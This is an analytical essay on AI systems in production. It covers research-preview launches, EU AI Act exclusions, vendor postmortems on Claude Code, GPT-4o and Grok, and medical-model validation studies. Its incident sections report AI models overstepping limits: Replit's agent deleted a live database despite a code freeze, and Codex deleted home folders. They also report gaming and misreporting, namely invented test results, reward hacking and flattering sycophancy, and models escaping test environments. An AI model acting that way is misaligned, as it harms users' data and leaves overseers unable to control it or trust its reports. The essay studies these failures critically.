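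By the definition used here, ChatGPT was a production system almost at once. Within a day people were asking it to debug code and do their homework, and none of its developers was watching those conversations. By mid-January 2023 OpenAI had a waitlist for a paid version. The "research preview" label described the company's intentions in November 2022 but did not limit how many people could come to depend on the system.

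That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called such systems "impressive but not robust", adding that the first demonstration amazes people and that the weaknesses appear after a hundred uses. For example, if a system fails on 2% of requests, a new user has a 98% chance that the first request will succeed and an 87% chance of at least one failure in the first hundred.

Laboratories have since used the same label for agents. OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf, as a research preview in January 2025, and Anthropic did the same with its programming agent Claude Code a month later. The label is harder to justify for agents, because a user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may already have sent an order or deleted a file by the time anyone reads the record of what it did.

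### Learning from users, at whose risk

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". It presented ChatGPT as the latest step in releasing "increasingly safe and useful AI systems" and said that lessons from the earlier releases of GPT-3 and Codex had shaped the safeguards. It hoped that users would report "issues that we are not already aware of", and was particularly interested in unintended harm that might arise in ordinary use.

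A public preview can reveal rare failures that a small test would probably miss. If one conversation in 100,000 goes dangerously wrong, a team that holds 1,000 test conversations has a 1% chance of seeing it happen, while a million users with one conversation each would see it about ten times. A preview can also show how people respond to a product. Before ChatGPT's release, neither the private testers nor the employees who placed bets came close to predicting how people would take to it.

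Users don't report every failure they meet, though. If they report one in ten, the company can expect one report from those ten conversations, and there is a 37% chance that it gets none. Users are least likely to report confident wrong answers, the first fault on OpenAI's list, because they don't notice them. At the insurer, no customer whose claim had been wrongly paid would have complained.

Kahn mentions critics who thought that releasing ChatGPT was itself dangerous and a sign that OpenAI had turned towards commerce. He adds that a cynic might connect the release date with the investment OpenAI was then raising, though the company called the timing a coincidence. The more general objection is that the company learns from a wrong answer while the person who relied on it suffers the consequences. A list of faults shifts some of the responsibility to users without telling them which of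 their answers are wrong. The consequences can also fall on people who never used the program or accepted its risks, such as a patient whose doctor consulted it.

Supporters can reply that the preview was free, that OpenAI stated the faults openly, and that it is better to discover problems in a weak system than in a strong one. The last point is persuasive only if the company delays the next release until it has dealt with what it learned, and if the mistakes are small enough to undo. Calling a release a research preview guarantees neither. The insurer could have learned most of what a launch would teach it, while keeping the risk itself, by having a handler approve every payment for two months.

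### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes research from products regardless of what a company calls a release. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, contains two exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system before it goes on the market or into service. According to the preamble, as published by the Future of Life Institute, the exclusions are meant to respect freedom of science and support innovation, and the Act applies in full if the research leads to a product within its scope.

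Under the Act, a company makes a system available on the market when it supplies the system to others as part of its business, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A free public preview by a company that plans to sell the result would almost certainly meet this definition. The research exclusion is limited to a "sole" purpose, so it doesn't cover a release that serves both science and business, as ChatGPT's did. The Act came into force in 2024, too late to apply to that launch. Putting a system into service includes a company's own use, so the insurer can't avoid the Act by keeping its model in-house.

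| Stage at the insurer | Probable position under the Act |
| --- | --- |
| The analyst scores old claims in a notebook | Excluded as development |
| The analyst shows managers a dozen claims | Excluded as development |
| The model decides real customers' claims in a one-month trial | Testing in real-world conditions, which the exclusion doesn't cover |
| The nightly script pays claims | In service, so the Act applies |

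The Act's requirements then depend on the risk category of the use, and the heaviest apply to high-risk systems. A lawyer would need to determine whether a claims model falls into that category. The exclusions apply only to this Act, so data-protection rules still cover the analyst's notebook, which is full of diagnoses.

The Act lets a company test a high-risk system temporarily in real conditions without the test counting as a launch, if the company meets certain conditions. Participants generally have to give informed consent beforehand. The company must tell them how long the test will last, that they can leave at any time without being disadvantaged, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. By contrast, people who sign up for a research preview normally get a list of known faults and a feedback button.

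*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this route to high-risk systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The same amendment postponed the obligations on high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Until those obligations apply, a company has less to gain from choosing a supervised test over a launch.

A promotional video doesn't supply anyone with a system, so it doesn't by itself put anything on the market. Misleading videos are mainly a matter for consumer law. But the Act defines a system's "intended purpose" partly by its provider's promotional materials and statements, so if a company shows its product driving without help, or paying claims without a handler, regulators may later judge the product by that use.

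## Company reports on failures in production

Users see the faults in a live system, but the company holds the code, settings and test results that would explain them. A postmortem makes some of this information public. Five incidents between April 2025 and April 2026, all in products built on large language models, are documented well enough to compare what the company changed, where an experiment affected the live service, why tests missed the fault, who noticed it and when, and what the company did differently afterwards.

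### Three changes to Claude Code

From early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it was getting worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness, the software around the model. The model's weights had not changed.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting from high to medium, because on high the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown that medium was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in the program and made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium and many disliked the results. Anthropic restored high as the default on 7 April. The tests had detected the loss in capability, and Anthropic misjudged how much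 users would mind it, so InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) seems wrong to count this among the faults that the company's tests failed to catch.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that contained a bug. At each turn, an agent's software sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic keeps recent conversations in a temporary cache so that the model doesn't have to process them again from scratch. After a long pause, the conversation is no longer in the cache, and reprocessing it takes a lot of computation. The company therefore decided to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. But the code removed it again on every later turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning.

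For example, a developer might leave the agent repairing a payment program and go to lunch. After the break, the agent finds that the program stores amounts in cents and edits a function to match. A few turns later the edit is still there but the reasoning behind it is gone, so the agent may wrongly change the function back to euros. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive. The bug also kept the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast.

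Human reviewers, automatic reviewers, several kinds of test and the company's own staff all missed the bug. The staff who were supposed to notice problems were running a different program from the one customers used. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. An unrelated change to the way the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, and an internal experiment with message queues made it even harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days.

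The corner case was also more common than it seemed to the company. Willison (2026) had 11 idle sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. To shorten its answers, the company added a line to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop with this line. They deleted it on 20 April. The drop appeared with both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, which makes it less likely to be chance.

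A drop of that size is hard to measure. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks and a new prompt lowers this to 77%. A team would need to run about 2,900 separate tasks with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Narayanan's agent tests cost $1.84 a run, and at that price one comparison would cost about $10,700. Running the same tasks with both prompts would require fewer runs, but a team that edits its prompt every week will probably still test too little. Ten undetected drops of 3% each would leave an agent with 74% of its original success rate.

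Anthropic responded with changes to its process:

- More of its staff would use exactly the version that customers have.
- Every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model.
- Instructions written for one model would apply only to that model.
- Changes that might lower quality would reach users gradually, after a waiting period.

The company also ran its code-reviewing tool on the faulty change. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but a test on code already known to be faulty doesn't show how many false alarms the tool would raise in normal use.

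### Requests on servers meant for a future feature

Anthropic had a similar failure the previous summer. On 5 August 2025, its software began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary of the company's account, these servers were set up for an unreleased version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers misdirected many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

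Two more faults began in late August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, which corrupted some answers until 2 September. A hidden bug in the compiler that translates code for those chips disrupted the step that shortlists the most likely next pieces of text. The bug affected the small model Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists the symptoms as odd characters, broken code and weaker answers.

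Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it missed these problems. Its evaluations did not detect what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A test that scores only the final answer misses mistakes that the model corrected along the way, although a user may have seen them or paid for the extra work. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The practitioner with sensitive client data described a similar restriction to Shome and colleagues.

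Users therefore had to find the faults. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks them for detailed reports that helped it isolate two of the bugs. The routing error had lasted 30 days. The log also records how the company's account changed as it learned more. On 9 September Anthropic described two faults, both fixed, and said the routing error had affected a small percentage of requests. Three days later it added another affected model, and its full postmortem of 17 September described three faults and gave the figure of 16%.

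Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, evaluations in more places, and better tools for investigating complaints without reading private conversations. The programmer Mike Hearn, whom InfoQ quotes, objected that the company was relying on evaluations where an ordinary test would do. The code Anthropic published for the compiler bug only printed results for a person to read, with no test that failed automatically if they were wrong. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because the most likely items in a list have one correct answer, which a program can check. It applies less well to the two faults caused by wrong settings. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running the same models on three makes of chip was worth the trouble, since every change needs checking on all three.

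### A model that users preferred in tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI described the changes behind this sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). To adjust a model's behaviour, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and trains it to produce more answers like those that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

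An example with invented scores shows how that can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model could give either of two answers.

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with the main signal only | Total with 60% main, 40% thumbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

If the thumbs signal has weight w, the two answers tie when 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w, which gives w = 1/3. Above that weight, training rewards flattery, even though neither signal is faulty on its own and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

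OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each looked beneficial. It then combined the changes into one model, and the combination seems to have caused the failure, as entanglement would predict. The combined model passed the company's standard evaluations and did well in an A/B test with a small number of users, but that test relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had just become a training signal. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then raises its score in the test.

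OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out this contradiction to Fortune (2025) the day before the company withdrew the update. In Stoica and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had specified what it wanted but not how to check for it.

Before the launch, experienced testers said that the model felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because its metrics were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

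VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints after the launch that the chatbot supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It edited the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the faulty version had been in service for four to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

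OpenAI now treats problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned a trial stage for volunteers, and promised to announce small updates. The rule on testers' impressions could block many harmless updates if testers are often uneasy without cause, but OpenAI gives no figure for how often that happens.

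### Retired instructions in Grok

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that fed the chatbot brought back instructions that xAI had retired. They stayed active for 16 hours.

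Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports some of the update's wording, which told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The update also made Grok draw on existing posts on X, including extremist ones, and repeat their views.

The xAI failure resembles the one at Knight Capital, where a new installation restarted a trading function that had been out of use for nine years. In both cases the company had stopped using something without deleting it, and an unrelated update switched it on. As reported, xAI explained how the instructions got into the live service, but not what testing the update had gone through.

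People noticed the fault within hours because Grok's replies on X are public. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes a post from Grok's account crediting X's millions of users with helping xAI identify the problem quickly. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025), an AFP report, adds that X deleted some of the posts several hours after they appeared, as outrage grew. Similar replies in a private chatbot conversation could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

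xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published Grok's new instructions. Its explanation may be incomplete, however. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, xAI had changed the chatbot's published instructions a few days earlier, over the 4 July weekend, and told it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Both changes may have contributed. The company's account makes the episode an accident with old code, whereas the weekend edit was a deliberate choice. Publishing the new instructions lets outsiders read what Grok receives now, but they can't use them to work out what it received on 8 July.

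### One database for development and live data

Replit runs a service in which an agent writes programs from customers' descriptions. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, head of the company SaaStr. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. By SaaStr's account, he had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. When some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran destructive commands despite the freeze. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, the agent reportedly also invented test results and data.

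At that time Replit used one database for preview, testing and live use, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin had assumed that the databases were separate. Testing his program could hardly have exposed the problem, because the program worked as intended. The danger came from giving an experimental session permission to change live data.

Withholding permission is more reliable than instructing an agent not to do something, because small failure rates add up over many steps. An agent that obeys a prohibition 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 actions. Writing the rule in capitals may raise the 99.9% a little, but an agent without access to the live database can't delete it.

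Lemkin noticed at once because his data had disappeared. The agent had told him there was no backup, but heise online reports that one existed. It also reports that the program was a demonstration, though it contained some real data. Lemkin estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the failure unacceptable. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the company responded by separating development and production databases for all new programs. On 1 August Replit (2025) also announced a redesigned screen to make the two databases easier to tell apart. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can access live data only through a read-only copy.

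The agent can still affect the production database, because its changes to the structure of the development database, such as deleting a column, carry over when the customer publishes an update. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and asks for approval, so the last safeguard is a person. Some older projects that customers had copied from one another also kept sharing a database until June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his data.

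### Failures in summer 2026

A year later, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in Codex, the company's programming tool (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most of these users had given the agent full access to their computers and turned off the sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. When the model needed a temporary folder, it tried to change the setting that records where the user's home folder is, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. The Replit incident had already shown why an agent's workspace should be separate from valuable data, but Codex users could remove that separation themselves.

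The most serious disclosure of that summer came on 30 July 2026, when Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The company had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. Anthropic says that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but that a wrong setting in an outside company's test environment had left them connected.

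In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment, with no second barrier behind it. Except for some high-risk tests, it reviewed only samples of evaluation records, after the fact. Anthropic looked into its own tests because OpenAI had disclosed that OpenAI's own models had escaped from a sealed test environment, not because of a user report or an evaluation result.

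Anthropic then added software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, and asked partners to check before every evaluation that the environment is closed. It also considers the models' own conduct a problem, because they were willing to act harmfully to solve a task. It was still investigating the causes when it published these measures.

The same document contains the clearest admission by any of these companies that rough research code causes trouble in production. Anthropic trains models in thousands of practice environments, which set a task and score the result automatically. In spring 2026 its teams were producing environments faster than it could vet them, and some of the environments let a model earn a high score by cheating. Some training runs had also accidentally scored the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic avoids because it could teach a model to hide what it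 is doing. When engineers investigated the accidental scoring, they found several wrong settings and other problems that came from "messy code accumulating over time".

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. Even so, human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the July incidents but has not confirmed this. Published figures for the time lost to a late cleanup are rare, and this one excludes the engineers' work and the delay to other projects.

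### Users as detectors

In every one of the five incidents from 2025 and early 2026, users complained before any of the company's tests had identified the fault.

| Fault | Time in service | What led the company to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 34 days | Users' complaints |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 15 days | Users' complaints |
| Claude Code: length limit | 4 days | A wider evaluation, run because of the complaints |
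| Claude: three infrastructure faults | Up to 30 days | Users' complaints |
| GPT-4o: flattery | 4 to 5 days | Users' complaints and internal signals, after testers' doubts |
| Grok: retired instructions | 16 hours | Public reaction to its posts |
| Replit: shared database | Unknown | The customer whose data the agent deleted |

This is weaker evidence against the tests than it seems, because a fault caught before release never becomes an incident. If a company's tests catch 95 faults out of 100, users will still be the first to find the other five. Anthropic mentions one such catch in its August 2026 document. In February it had discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, because the model had begun to write notes to an imagined reviewer and to game its rewards. Companies have little reason to publish such catches separately.

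The table is more informative about monitoring after release, where a company could have noticed first. Companies respond to plain outages very quickly. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) logs an outage on 16 June in which errors began at 17:23, the first public notice followed six minutes later, and service was back to normal in about two hours. OpenAI (2026) describes a faulty configuration update on 25 July that disrupted ChatGPT twice, for 51 and then 34 minutes. A failed request produces an error that software can count, whereas a poor answer looks like any other answer. Grok's posts are the exception, since anyone on X could see what was wrong with them.

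Users can reveal a small drop in reliability because there are so many of them. Suppose again that an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, and that each user gives it 20 tasks a week. Even at the old rate, 8.7% of users would have a bad week, with seven or more failures, by chance. At the new rate, 15.6% would. Among 10,000 users, bad weeks would rise from about 870 to 1,560, which a company could hardly miss if it counted them. But about 870 of those 1,560 users would have had a bad week anyway, so an engineer who investigates complaints one by one will mostly find nothing. Anthropic says that in early March it had trouble telling the reports from normal variation in feedback.

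Users' logs are better evidence than their impressions. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that the agent had shifted towards editing code without studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic did not confirm all of her claims, but these symptoms match the causes it found. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a security company that measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the company's method, and hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 3%, which covers only the length limit.

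Complaints can also suggest a fault that doesn't exist, or that differs from what users suppose. OpenAI investigated after users reported that Codex had declined. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault behind a steady decline, only several smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features.

Users never report some faults. People who enjoy flattery don't complain about it, and most of those who tried the new GPT-4o in the A/B test seemed to like it. A commenter quoted by InfoQ notes that a person working with an agent can see a drop in quality and correct course, while in an automated pipeline nobody sees it until several tasks later. The insurer's nightly script would be such a pipeline, so if it ran on a model rented from Anthropic, it could not have added to the reports that Anthropic depended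 on in 2025.

### What the reports leave out

Most companies don't publish postmortems like these. Even Anthropic said in 2025 that it did not normally share so much technical detail. It published its postmortem after weeks of public complaints from customers who could describe the faults precisely and switch to another provider. Failures in systems without such customers, such as an insurer's internal scripts, are probably more common and leave no public record.

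A company also chooses which causes to report. Nolan writes that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong with Claude Code and that users were largely to blame, and some users felt "gaslit". Many suspected that the company was short of computing power and was lowering quality to save it. Anthropic replied that its infrastructure was under strain but that the faults had specific technical causes, and it has said repeatedly that it never lowers quality on purpose.

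The two explanations partly overlap. Lower reasoning effort and shorter conversations save computing power, whatever the motive. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave a reason that also served customers, since resuming a very long conversation after a break could use up a large part of a subscriber's allowance. Outsiders cannot determine the motive because only Anthropic has access to its internal discussions.

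Outsiders can check some other claims. One Reddit user reported that Claude Code's prompt still included instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed the length limit. An investigator with access to the company's own records could check claims more thoroughly, and Anthropic has allowed this for the July 2026 incidents. Its agreement gives METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the relevant transcripts and lets it question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement's initial period was eight weeks.

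None of the companies says how many changes it made without trouble. If Anthropic made 30 changes to Claude Code between 4 March and 20 April, one in ten caused a serious fault; if it made 300, the rate was one in 100, which would be respectable for software that changes every day. The companies also don't report whether their carefully engineered changes failed less often than their hasty ones. The reports can therefore show that mixing experiments with a live service led to a particular failure, but not that it makes failure more likely.

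The reports can reasonably be read as evidence of discipline. To write one, a company needs records of what it changed and when, the ability to retest the parts of a version separately, and people who will admit mistakes in public. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o within a day because it had kept a working copy, which is one of the tests on the Google engineers' checklist. Anthropic found and reversed three overlapping faults in under seven weeks. Clive Chan, who works for its competitor OpenAI, praised the 2025 postmortem. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to find incidents of its own that it might otherwise have missed.

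A fix can seem slower to the people waiting for it. Dave Kennedy, the head of the security company that measured the 47% drop, told reporters he was glad that Anthropic was dealing with the problem but that "a month to get this out is crummy". Readers can also test the reports by comparing their promises with what happened next. In September 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations. Seven months later, its evaluations failed to catch the problem with the length limit, and it promised broader ones. The 2025 faults were in servers and a compiler, and the later one was in a line of a prompt, so Anthropic may have kept its first promise and still missed the later fault.

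## Studies of medical models in use

Hospitals keep records of what happened to their patients, so their researchers can check a model without help from the company that made it. Users of ChatGPT or Claude Code rarely have such records. Medicine therefore offers the most direct comparisons between a developer's reported results and what others later found.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. Epic Systems sells the software many American hospitals use for patient records. In 2018 it added a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model uses the same kind of formula as the insurer's, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

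Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63.

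Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709 (67%). Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 460.

The two AUCs differ partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from hospital bills and treated the moment a clinician intervened as the start of sepsis. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, the score jumps at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at noon. The score looks like an early warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. This resembles data leakage, and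 the Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little value to hospitals or patients.

Michigan's result is only one of several. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside checks of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Researchers are more likely to check a system they already doubt, so published checks may make medical models look worse than they typically are. Even so, a hospital could not have told from Epic's figure where in that range its own AUC would fall.

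### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Wong, who had also worked on the 2021 study, tested it with Currey and other colleagues in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They used scores the model produced in live use during 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new model's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, while the old model's was 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites.

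To compare the sites, the researchers set each alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases it could score. The model can't reliably score patients in their first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. The last column below counts those patients as missed.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
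| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 48% |

A hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. At Michigan, the model would catch fewer cases at Emory's threshold of 37 than it does at 14. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on infections patients already have when they arrive than on those that develop in hospital, so it would do better at hospitals where most sepsis starts in the emergency department.

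Staff were also using the alerts while the researchers collected the data. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to decide who had sepsis, so the alerts could have made some of the model's predictions look correct. Sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels, which makes a large effect unlikely. A cleaner design would have run both versions without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care and could not switch them off for a study.

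Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested the model before using it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report the test in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They trained the model on about 250,000 local visits and stored its scores for another 198,494 without showing them to clinicians, which is the "shadow" stage that engineers described in interviews. They then applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits. The first gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89, the second 2,366 cases and 0.94, and the third 3,881 cases and 0.85. A hospital therefore has to choose a definition before it can say how good the model is, much as the insurer has to decide whose judgement counts as correct.

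The two studies differ on how much the new model still relies on clinicians' suspicions. Wong and colleagues found that its AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 when they counted only scores from before clinicians had acted. In the Massachusetts study, counting only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis, cut the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose in the same comparison, so the restriction may also have changed the mix of patients.

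Neither study measured whether patients did better. Hospitals have been slow to switch to the new version. Epic told the researchers that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

### Google's eye model in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetic patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away to be read, which could take up to ten weeks. Google had a model that detected the disease with over 90% accuracy and could, in principle, return a result within ten minutes.

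*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes eight months of visits to 11 Thai clinics, where Google's researchers watched nurses use the system and interviewed them. The model rejects eye photographs that are too poor to judge. Nurses often photographed dozens of patients an hour in bad light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Clinics told patients whose photographs were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Slow internet connections delayed the other screenings, and one nurse said a clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

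The problems arose even though the model read the images accurately. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), apparently the accuracy study that ran alongside the fieldwork, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5% for the specialists who checked each image. It caught 91.4% of such cases, and the specialists caught 84.8%.

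The same thing happens at the insurer if the model sends every smudged scan to a handler. Its accuracy on the readable claims stays high, but customers with smudged scans wait longer and handlers get more work. A held-out test of only readable scans doesn't measure the delay or the extra work.

Google changed the procedure during the study. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, writes that eye specialists began to review the rejected pictures with the patient's records, whereas the clinic had been referring all of these patients automatically. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey but took more of the specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save.

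Google's partners have since used the model on more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew a random sample of pictures from 45 sites and had three ophthalmologists grade each one. Among the pictures it accepted, the model caught 97.0% of severe cases and correctly rated 96.4% of the others as not severe. It understaged four of the 146 severe cases, but rated all 146 as bad enough for a referral. By the formula for clean records, the true miss rate could still be about 2%.

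These are good results from daily service, but the sample favours the model somewhat, because the researchers kept only pictures on which all three graders agreed. Several of the researchers also worked for Google or its sister company Verily. The model still rejected more pictures than the ophthalmologists did, 947 of the 4,537 (20.9%) against 596, so people could read at least 351 of the pictures it rejected. Among patients over 60, it rejected almost a third. Google could make the model less strict, but that would make it somewhat less accurate.

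The accuracy of other companies' eye models varies much more. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several in India and found that they caught between 59.7% and 97.7% of cases and correctly cleared between 14% and 96% of healthy patients.

### Recalls of devices with AI in them

Single studies can't show how often medical models fail, so some researchers count recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched the US Food and Drug Administration's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had cleared. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, and 109 of the recalls were for errors in diagnosis or measurement.

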